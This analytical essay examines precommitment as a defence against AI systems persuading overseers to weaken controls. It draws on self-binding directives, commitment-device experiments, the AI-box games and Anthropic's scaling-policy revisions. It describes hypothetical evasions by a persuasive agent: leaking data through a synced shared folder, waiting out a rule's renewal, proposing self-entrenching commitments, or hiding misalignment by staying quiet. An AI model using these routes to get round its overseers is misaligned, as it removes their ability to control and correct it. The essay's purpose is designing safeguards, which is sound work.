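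The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). German law makes advance directives binding in mental health care but does not explicitly provide for self-binding ones. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

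Many patients would like the option of self-binding. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey in which 77 per cent of 932 people with the disorder thought self-binding was a good idea. Of the 565 who gave written reasons the researchers could use, 82 per cent were in favour, and 89 per cent of these said that illness distorted their thinking. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained involuntarily (36 per cent against 25 per cent), so unfamiliarity with detention does not explain the support.

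However, only 5.6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people thought the idea was good. Among the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40 per cent said that their thinking when unwell was valid.

Someone other than the patient therefore has to decide whether the patient can still make the decision. The directive asks clinicians to override a refusal, and the main worry Gergel and colleagues identify is how clinicians who step in early can be sure that capacity is impaired. Waiting makes the impairment clearer but allows more of the harm the directive was meant to prevent. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts meant to take effect when the patient is most likely still legally competent, and opposes them for that disorder. Without a finding of incapacity,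 a clinician who enforces such a contract is overruling a competent adult's decision about their own body.

### When the overseer is lucid

An overseer convinced by a memo would still pass any test of mental capacity. They can explain the decision, weigh the risks and answer questions, perhaps better than before they read the memo. If the laboratory's rule applied only to overseers who had lost their judgement, it would never cover the persuaded overseers it is needed for.

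Property law has dealt with people who are competent but easily pressured. In *Russell's Appeal*, an 1874 case about the power to revoke a settlement of property, the Pennsylvania court accepted that people might tie their own hands against "the urgent importunities of others", but it required clear evidence that they had meant to. If the document just left out a power to revoke, the court would presume a mistake. The restriction depended on a deliberate decision, made in advance, to guard against a foreseeable kind of pressure, and did not require proof that the person had since become incompetent.

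A laboratory can do the same by stating the danger in the rule and making release from it depend on something other than the overseer's state of mind. An engineer ordered to end the network review then checks whether the test results are attached and meet the standard. The engineer does not have to judge whether the head of research is thinking clearly, which would be difficult and insulting.

The rule should also apply to the change no matter who proposes it. If it covered only proposals from AI systems, an agent could persuade a researcher, who would then in good faith propose ending the review as their own idea.

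The LessWrong post *Precommitments* illustrates the advantage of a rule like ending the review only after a test. It describes two women who object to paying for factory farming. Mary considers each dish separately, which means asking about suppliers, prices and the effect of her order on the restaurant. Jane never eats animal products. She sometimes refuses dishes that would do no harm, but she depends much less on information from people who want to sell her food.

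A precommitment will sometimes hold back an overseer who is right. This is easier to defend than forcing treatment on a competent patient, because the overseer loses control over a setting that belongs to the laboratory, not over their own body. But many patients with bipolar disorder have been through several episodes, recovered each time, and seen how their judgement changed. Overseers usually lack such evidence, and one who was wrongly convinced may never find out. A laboratory could collect it by giving overseers persuasive memos that it knows to be wrong, mixed in with sound ones, and counting how many of each convince them. If almost none of the wrong memos convinced them, the laboratory would have much less reason to bind them.

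### Pausing when an AI argues for its own improvement

Another LessWrong post, *Proposal*, suggests that an AI system's argument should trigger closer scrutiny. The author worries about a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, that lacks the computing power to become much more capable. Such a system might persuade its own laboratory to provide more, and people who would otherwise have tried to stop it would then be helping it.

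Laboratories would publicly commit to a pause of perhaps four months in developing any agentic system that tries to persuade them to improve it further. They would cut the system off from the internet, prevent it from running code, secure it against theft and stop training it. They would then audit it for misalignment, including misalignment that it hides by behaving well. If no existing method could detect such deception, the laboratory would have to invent one during the pause. The author thinks a laboratory could plausibly do this if it devoted all its resources to the problem, because the method would only need to work on that one system.

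The author also expects the commitment to deter an AI system that knows about it from arguing for its own improvement, because the system would expect an audit to follow. The laboratory would then seldom have to pause. This is precommitment in Schelling's sense, and it depends on the system believing that the laboratory would follow through. The author puts the chance of the laboratory doing so at over 50 per cent, counting on pressure from staff and the public and assuming that a leading laboratory would be more than four months ahead of its rivals. With a competitor a few weeks behind, the laboratory would be much more tempted to abandon the pause. Anthropic has since revised a pause commitment of its own.

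Suppose an honest agent discovers that a fault in its training makes it mishandle confidential data, and correctly says that further training would fix it. The laboratory would have to stop training it for four months, so it could not apply the fix during that time. Isolating the agent would at least prevent leaks in the meantime. But the audit would not settle whether to do the training, because it would look for deception, and an agent's honesty does not determine whether it is correct. The post acknowledges that the pause might catch an aligned system or keep it from making a useful argument, and that a more dangerous laboratory might then get ahead. It calls this unlikely but gives no evidence. Exempting fault reports would help the honest agent, but a manipulative one could then present its case for improvement as a fault report.

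A system that learns to stay silent is a harder problem, because silence is what the deterrent is supposed to produce. The author acknowledges that the laboratory might still expand a quiet, well-behaved system for profit. No argument would have triggered an audit first. Arguing could even become evidence of alignment. Suppose there were equal numbers of aligned and misaligned systems, and 50 per cent of the aligned ones argued for their own improvement but only 10 per cent of the misaligned ones did. An argument would then be five times as likely to come from an aligned system. Aligned systems might also keep quiet to avoid the pause, but either way the laboratory would do better to audit its systems on a schedule, whether or not they argue.

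The trigger is also vague. The author does not define "agentic", suggesting that people will know agency when they see it, and excludes a language model that argues for improvement in response to a prompt. But agents usually work from instructions too. If a manager asks an agent how the laboratory could get better results and it recommends more training, that could be called either an answer or an attempt at persuasion. The people deciding might include some whom the agent has already persuaded, and they would have a motive to call it an answer.

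Other proposals use triggers that are easier to check. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a pause when a model fails evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends a pause if a laboratory makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, and has not put protective measures in place. "Plausibly" still leaves room for argument, but much less. Both triggers measure what AI can do, so a persuasive memo would not set off either one.

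Any request to remove the network review could trigger the planted-request test. Nobody would have to decide whether the system was agentic or whose idea the request was. A test is also far less disruptive than a four-month pause, so false alarms would do less harm and honest agents would have less reason to keep quiet.

### Harmful precommitments

A persuasive system may also persuade people to bind themselves. Strotz asked whether society should let a man sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and *Precommitments* warns that people who can bind themselves without limit are exposed to scams and voluntary slavery. The laboratory's agent might propose in its memo that the review end automatically after another 10,000 clean requests and that nobody be able to restore it without six months of study, presenting this as a safeguard against overseers who panic. If the head of research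 agreed, the laboratory would have used precommitment to remove its own oversight, and it could not restore the review for at least six months even if a reviewer noticed something wrong.

Some promises that limit what people can do to an AI system may be worthwhile. *Precommitments* suggests that future systems might offer guarantees about safety in return for credible promises from humans. But a promise never to retrain a system would prevent its developers from correcting it, however good the guarantee had seemed. A laboratory should therefore demand much stronger evidence before promising not to tighten a control than before promising not to loosen one. It should also settle the terms before the system that would benefit can argue for them.

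## How people escape their own commitments

A laboratory that adopts a rule protecting its network review relies on its staff to keep it later. To study whether people keep such commitments, economists have offered them commitment devices and recorded what they did over the following months. The devices helped on average, but many of the people who signed up failed anyway. A laboratory could fail in similar ways.

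### The field experiments

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in this restriction.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher device with smokers at the same bank. The smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

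John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with another Philippine bank, whose clients promised to deposit a fixed sum every week or two towards a goal such as school fees. If they fell three payments behind, the bank closed the account, gave a penalty to charity and returned the rest. Clients chose their own penalty, with a minimum of about a day's wage.

| Device | Share who accepted | Average effect of being offered it | Share of those accepting who fell short |
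|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | Savings up by 411 pesos (about $8) after a year | 50% made no deposit after the first |
| Deposit lost by those who still smoke | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a nicotine test after a year | 66% failed the test at six months |
| Penalty for missed savings payments | 27% | Savings up by 585 pesos (about $14) by the goal date | 55% defaulted |

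The effects are large but less certain than they look. The 411 pesos was about 80 per cent of what clients had in the bank at the start, and only 9 to 15 per cent of the smokers in the control group passed the test after a year. But Ashraf and colleagues also sent staff to encourage a third group of clients to save, without offering them the locked account, and the difference in average savings between that group and those offered the account was not statistically significant. The range for smokers depends on assumptions about the people the bank could not test, and two of the three researchers had ties to stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

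*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment at a data-entry firm in India that paid workers for each field they entered accurately. The experiment had 102 participants, according to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. On random days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate for the day if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. Someone who trusted themselves to work hard would have no reason to accept those terms, but workers set a target 36 per cent of the time. Those who did produced about 6 per cent more, roughly the effect of an 18 per cent rise in the rate.

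### Never signing up

The easiest way to avoid keeping a commitment is not to make one, and in most studies only 10 to 30 per cent of people accept a commitment contract. This low uptake matters more because the people who accept are not generally the ones who need a contract.

The evidence is mixed on whether people with self-control problems are more likely to commit themselves. In the Indian firm, output rose as payday approached, and the workers whose output rose most were 49 per cent more likely than the others to set targets. They seem to have known they had trouble working for a distant reward. Ashraf and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, though there was no clear effect among men. But John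 found that, among people with the same pattern of impatience, those who admitted to strong temptation were less likely to sign the contract. She suggests they could tell it was too weak for them.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason to doubt that people choose commitments because they understand their own self-control problems. The researchers offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and contracts that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. When the researchers made people more aware of their self-control problems, fewer wanted a contract.

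If a laboratory let each research team choose whether to adopt the rule protecting the network review, the teams that most need the rule might decline it, because a team that is sure no memo could sway it sees little point in the rule. The laboratory should therefore apply the rule to every team.

A laboratory should also check that the rule has taken effect. In John's experiment, 159 people signed the contract, but 45 never paid the opening deposit, so it never bound them. A laboratory would be doing much the same if it announced that the head of research could no longer end the review but left the head's permission to do so in the software.

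### Choosing a weak penalty, and paying it

Eighty per cent of John's clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, and ninety per cent of the smokers opened their accounts with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, about a dollar. The smokers could add more later, but those who failed had an average of 277 pesos at stake by the end, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. This doesn't prove that larger stakes help people quit, since smokers who were succeeding had more reason to keep paying in.

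John's explanation is that people misjudge how tempted they will be. Suppose a client gives up 100 units of enjoyment by saving this week and gains 150 later, but when the week comes she gives later rewards only half their weight. Saving is then worth 75 to her, so she needs an immediate penalty of at least 25 to go through with it. If she expects to give later rewards 60 per cent of their weight, she will think a penalty of 10 is enough. She chooses 10, stops saving when the week comes, and pays the penalty, which leaves her worse off than if she had no contract.

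In John's model, people choose the smallest penalty they think will work, because an emergency might force them to pay it. This leaves no margin for error, so even slight overconfidence makes the contract fail. More overconfident people also expect the contract to cost them less and are more likely to sign it.

Most of the clients who defaulted had probably chosen a contract that was never going to work for them, rather than being unlucky. John asked people in the study how often they had suffered emergencies such as illness or a lost job. The rate was 0.028 a week, which would make about 29 per cent of clients default over twelve weeks, since 1 − (1 − 0.028)^12 ≈ 0.29, but 55 per cent did. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas bad luck would have spread the defaults over the whole period. Derksen and colleagues report losses of the same kind in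 *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), a trial of HIV testing in Malawi in which many of the people who staked their own money lost it.

Suppose the laboratory requires anyone who ends the network review without the test results to write to the director explaining why. Before the memo arrives, this seems strict enough, because the head of research cannot imagine wanting to end the review. Once it arrives, the head weighs an hour of writing against months of faster research, and writes the letter. A bigger penalty, such as a formal reprimand, would deter more people, but someone who was sure the review was harmful might still accept the reprimand. Taking away the head's permission to end the review works better, because accepting a penalty would no longer allow the head to end it.

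### Redefining a breach

A person can also keep to the terms of a commitment while defeating its purpose. The bank in the smoking study scheduled the six-month test up to four weeks in advance, and a smoker could pass by quitting for a few days. Six months later, the bank retested the 29 people who had passed, with a day or two's notice and no money at stake, and 15 failed. Some of them had probably quit and then relapsed, like one woman who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, so nobody knows how many had stopped only for the test.

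Ashraf and colleagues noticed another loophole. A client who had promised to save a certain amount could borrow the shortfall from a friend for five minutes, deposit it, and then withdraw everything. They found no evidence that anyone did this, and neither did John, who used a similar account in part of her study. People don't always use available loopholes, but an AI agent that is good at getting around obstacles might look harder for them than a bank client would.

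In the network review, an agent might suggest saving its files to a shared folder that an outside partner's computer copies every hour. The agent would technically send no network requests, so the review would still be in place, but data would leave the laboratory unchecked. The laboratory could prevent this by making the rule cover any data that reaches an outside machine by any route. It should also keep the dates of the planted-request tests secret from the reviewers, who might otherwise pay attention only during test weeks.

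Reviewers could also stop paying attention. The locked savings account prevented people from taking money out, but nothing made them put any in. Of the 62 clients who set a target amount, only 6 had reached it after a year. John's experiment compared such a lock with the contract that required regular payments, and the contract raised savings about four times as much. A rule that only forbids ending the network review has the same weakness as the lock, because reviewers could stay in their jobs and approve every request within seconds. To require continued effort, as the contract did, the laboratory could plant bad requests every month and stop the agent's outside traffic if the reviewers caught too few of them.

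### Persuading the referee

Whoever decides whether a person has broken a commitment may be lenient. The experiments offer only a few hints about how often this happens, because the banks mostly applied simple tests. In the smoking study, a client who missed the test for a good reason, such as working in another town, could have three more weeks to take it. One client's test strip turned blue, a colour not on the scale, probably because of a tuberculosis medicine. The researchers counted this as a failure, but the bank returned the money.

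Both savings schemes let clients out of their commitments in an emergency if they showed a document such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. No client of either bank used this option in the first six months, perhaps because few had such an emergency. Requiring a document also meant that the bank didn't have to judge how convincing a client's story was.

At the laboratory, the referee is the engineer told to keep the review running unless the test results are attached. The engineer works with the head of research every day and may have read the same memo and liked it. Kaur and colleagues point out that an employer profits from workers' output, so it has its own reason to hold them to their targets. The engineer may instead gain from ending the review, so the referee should come from outside the research group and have pay and promotion that don't depend on the speed of the research.

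### Dropping the scheme at renewal

People can leave a fixed-term commitment without breaking it by declining to renew when it ends. When John's clients reached the end of their contracts, the bank offered them another, and 55 per cent declined. Among those who had defaulted, 71 per cent declined, and even among those who had met their goal, 35 per cent did. By contrast, clients renewed 109 of the 110 locked accounts whose chosen date had passed. But half of all the locked accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so renewing meant giving up very little for many of these clients.

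Dropping a commitment may be sensible. A client who lost a day's wages and saved nothing has learned that the contract doesn't suit them. The Indian workers seem to have learned in the same way. Many of them tried targets at first, and after two months the workers who slacked most when payday was far off were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose targets. But they saw the results of their choice the same day. John suggests that savers can go on misjudging themselves for years, because they blame each failure on something else, such as a bad month for business.

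An agent that wants the network review gone might therefore do best to wait. When the laboratory replaces the agent with a newer version or appoints a new head of research, someone will ask whether the old rule still applies, and the agent will only have to argue against renewing it. The laboratory might also rewrite the whole policy that contains the rule, as Anthropic did with the policy that contained its commitment to pause. The laboratory can make waiting less useful by having the review continue until someone decides to end it. It should also list every exception it grants because, like the savers, it may have dismissed each one as a special case.

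### The AI-box games

No one argued with the participants in these experiments. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set up a test that did involve argument. People had told him that a dangerous AI system would be easy to contain because its keepers could refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a text conversation with someone who was sure they would refuse. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could reject any argument, with or without a reason. Yudkowsky could not offer the gatekeeper real-world rewards, such as money, for letting the AI out.

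By his account, the first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two, as he describes in the essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008). He has never published the transcripts, and the players agreed not to reveal what was said.

Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. In fact they had volunteered to play, and most knew of Yudkowsky and his views. They also knew that opening the box would do no harm. Without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether he won with a good argument, by wearing the gatekeeper down, or because the gatekeeper found it more interesting to lose. Yudkowsky was also trying to show that people could be talked into opening the box, so he was not a neutral experimenter.

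If his account is accurate, the games show that some people who feel certain they can't be persuaded are wrong. They aren't evidence of how well a procedure would work, because the game didn't have one. The gatekeeper decided alone, had to keep listening, and could open the box by saying so. A laboratory that gave one engineer the same power over the network review, and made the engineer spend two hours discussing it with the agent, would have about the worst arrangement possible.

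### From temptation to persuasion

A smoker who lights a cigarette usually still thinks it would be better to quit, whereas the head of research who has accepted the agent's memo thinks the rule itself is a mistake and may feel a duty to get around it. This makes penalties less reliable than against temptation. But the head of research may also be calm and in no hurry, so a colleague with a good objection has a better chance of being heard.

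Organisations also differ from individuals. A laboratory can give the decision to several people, while John's clients had nobody to stop them from missing a payment. But a laboratory can also rewrite its rules, which her clients could not do with their contracts. The failure rates of 55 and 66 per cent are therefore not estimates of how often a laboratory would abandon a commitment, and nobody knows whether the real figure would be higher or lower.

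Some lessons don't depend on why people want to escape. If reviewers know when a test is coming, whether they are lazy or have become convinced that the review is pointless, the result won't show how they work the rest of the year. A permission left in the software is just as easy to use for a good reason as for a bad one. The finding about weak penalties is less certain to carry over, because John attributes it to impatience, which has nothing to do with arguments. It could still apply if overseers are as overconfident about resisting arguments as her clients were about saving. A laboratory that tests its overseers with deliberately wrong memos could check for this overconfidence by first asking them to predict how many they will approve.

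## How Anthropic's commitment to pause was revised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's staff argued for the change at a time when competitors were close behind the company, and as far as anyone outside it knows, no AI system did. The board approved the change, as the policy required. Anthropic published its reasons, so outsiders can ask whether it corrected a mistake or was argued out of a commitment it should have kept.

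### The policy up to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A model reaches level 3, for example, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training such a model, and stronger protection against misuse before releasing it. If it couldn't meet the requirements in time, it would pause. It also promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every three months and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

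Anthropic might loosen the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" in which AI would help to prevent a catastrophe. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first have to consult governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible. Competitors' carelessness was not a sufficient reason to loosen the restrictions. In a footnote on classifying models, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

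The board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The commitment to pause therefore bound Anthropic only as long as the board kept it.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions. The table gives the main changes in each.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind |
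| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; time between tests doubled to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; threshold for automating AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders taken out of the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped; public risk reports and safety goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
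| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust may request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, compares the exceptions in the first two versions. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards solely because another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the American government to regulate. The new exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

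The same version doubled the time between scheduled tests, from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late, and said that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. Even if so, a two-week grace period would have covered the delay. The change lets a model improve for twice as long before a scheduled test, although Anthropic kept a separate trigger for large increases in computing power. Anthropic also reported that it had replaced one test without updating the policy, and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of whether it followed them.

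In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An amended footnote extended this exception to sophisticated insiders in general. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put its level 3 safeguards into effect.

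### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now divides its safety measures into two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its existing level 3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strongest measures, such as security against theft by states, are now only on that list. Anthropic has replaced its old commitment to pause with a published list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

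In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic does promise to delay in one situation. The promise concerns a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In other situations, it "would strongly consider" pausing.

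### A pause while rivals continue

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change. In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a new version of the company's policy a month later, and led the work on it.

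Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would have less influence over how AI develops. He thinks some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. The pause might also have been long. Under the old policy, people expected the next level to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build that protection so quickly without stopping development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

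A pause might still help if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company can lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused without compelling evidence of danger would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire.

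Williams and Freund agree that one company can't solve this problem alone, but they think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. Nobody has tested this prediction or Anthropic's expectation that pausing alone would cause harm. Anthropic writes in its policy that the situation "has not yet arisen".

The argument about rivals also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the commitment, because the 2024 exception already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it, partly because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans until then. He also feared that other companies would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and that nobody would be alarmed.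 These practical reasons for revising early are much weaker if Anthropic reaches a threshold well ahead of everyone else, where the old exception would not have applied. The new promise to delay covers that case only if the model could automate AI research.

### Pressure on the people who measure the risk

A strict rule can make people less honest about whether it applies. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that missing a dangerous model would mean a loss of 20 units. If crossing the threshold only means adding filters, at a loss of 1 unit, the evaluators should declare it crossed at any chance above 1/20, or 5 per cent. If crossing it means a pause, at a loss of 16 units, the chance has to be above 16/20, or 80 per cent. With the same evidence, the evaluators would report that the model had crossed the threshold in the first case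 but not in the second.

Karnofsky says Anthropic did face this pressure. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His is only one person's account, and he wanted the policy changed, but it is also an awkward admission for a company to publish about its own safety work.

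Anthropic's log shows how much room the pressure had to affect the company's judgements. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming hard to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. A different finding would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful aims to an acceptable level, though it would not have forced a pause. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work.

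Anthropic's old policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was well below it. Anthropic did this with level 3, whose safeguards it was able to put in place. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same if that had meant pausing for years.

Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences milder. A company could instead keep the consequences and have outsiders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's approach makes it easier to write an honest risk report, but the finding then matters less. Some pressure also remains, because anyone at Anthropic who wants to avoid a delay now has a reason to conclude that a competitor is close behind.

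The planted-request test in the network review could go wrong in the same way. If too many misses would cut off the agent's outside traffic, staff who depend on the agent may count a doubtful catch as a catch. The laboratory should therefore have someone else score the test.

### Writing commitments in advance

Karnofsky also came to think that commitments are harder to write than he had expected. The old policy worked best where the target was ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) aimed at getting help with certain weapons. This required work from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he believes they would not have managed it without the policy.

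The security requirements worked less well. Some staff thought level 3 meant protecting the weights even from skilled employees who were authorised to use them, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others assumed a much lower standard. Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected more ordinary security work as a result. He adds that people who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

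Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that he had told Anthropic staff for years that they could not achieve security against state-backed hackers. He says they dismissed this, and some told him to defer to the company's head of security. If so, Anthropic could have discovered the problem before making the commitment. But Habryka's account also supports Karnofsky's claim that the commitment was unworkable, even though Habryka is one of the revision's harshest critics.

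Some commitments are much easier to write than a commitment to pause, because they don't depend on predicting what future models will be able to do. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic shouldn't avoid commitments like these just because it is hard to specify when to pause.

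### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy, and Karnofsky objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable. He thinks it should be hard for a company to drop a good policy for a bad reason, but not hard to make changes in general. He wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, because if they punish companies for admitting mistakes, companies will keep bad policies or never adopt ambitious ones.

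But staff had described the policy as much firmer. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, dismissed a critic who had said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replies that he was only pointing out that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy under a clause that lets it do so, and shares them.

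Hubinger's reading is correct about the text. But people deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or whether to press for stricter laws, needed to know what the company would do, and they could not rely on the text for that if the board could remove the condition before it applied. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think the commitment was binding and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. His own position seems to have been consistent. METR's 2023 proposal, which he helped develop, suggested an exception if incautious developers continued, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had been clear with him.

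A voluntary commitment is also enforced mainly by the damage to a company's reputation if it breaks the commitment. If outsiders judged every revision only on its merits, as Karnofsky would like, that penalty would mostly disappear. The company could then drop a commitment whenever it had an argument that seemed good enough, which is what a precommitment is supposed to prevent. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic couldn't revise the policy whenever it liked, because the new version took a year of hard work. He would like revisions to remain somewhat difficult, but less difficult than this one was.

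Other companies may follow Anthropic's example. Williams and Freund count eleven that have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and worry that some will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe any leading company would have paused for long under such a policy. He hopes companies will compete to publish better reports instead.

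### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options when it could no longer meet its own requirements. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could have openly dropped the commitment and replaced it, which they consider the best option.

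They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They are less worried about this than other critics are, because they had never thought a pause was likely. They value the new reports, particularly the coverage of internal models, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They say that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

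Their argument for honesty is partly persuasive, because if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better for everyone to know. But they assume the company would not have kept its word, which a commitment to pause was supposed to make less likely.

### Corrected or argued away

The board's approval doesn't settle the matter, because a bad argument can also persuade a board. Other tests are more useful, though they don't all give the same answer.

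One question is whether Anthropic had learned something new since making the commitment. It already knew about competition, which both the 2023 footnote and METR's proposed exception addressed. It also knew about the lack of regulation, which Karnofsky says didn't prompt the revision. On these points, Anthropic accepted an argument in 2026 that had been available in 2023. But it had also learned from experience that its tests gave ambiguous results and that the thresholds put pressure on the people applying them. Revising the commitment for those reasons looks much more like a correction. The question would be easier to answer if Anthropic had written down in 2023 what evidence would justify giving up the pause.

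Timing matters too, because people are most likely to accept a convenient argument for dropping a commitment just as it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic dropped the pause before any model had triggered it, which counts in its favour, although it expected the higher thresholds to matter soon. The timing of the smaller changes looks worse, because Anthropic extended the testing interval after missing a deadline and narrowed the security standard in the month it first had to meet it. Each change may have been sensible, but people looking for a way out would have made the same changes at the same times.

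A correction should also be about as large as the fault. Anthropic could have let outsiders apply the thresholds if the evaluators were under pressure, and set lower security requirements if the existing ones were impossible. It considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a fair objection to an easy standard, but the company could have chosen one that was difficult and still possible, as it says it did for its new commitments. Karnofsky would probably answer that any fixed trigger for a pause might turn out to be wrong, but Anthropic still removed more than it needed to in order to fix the faults it described.

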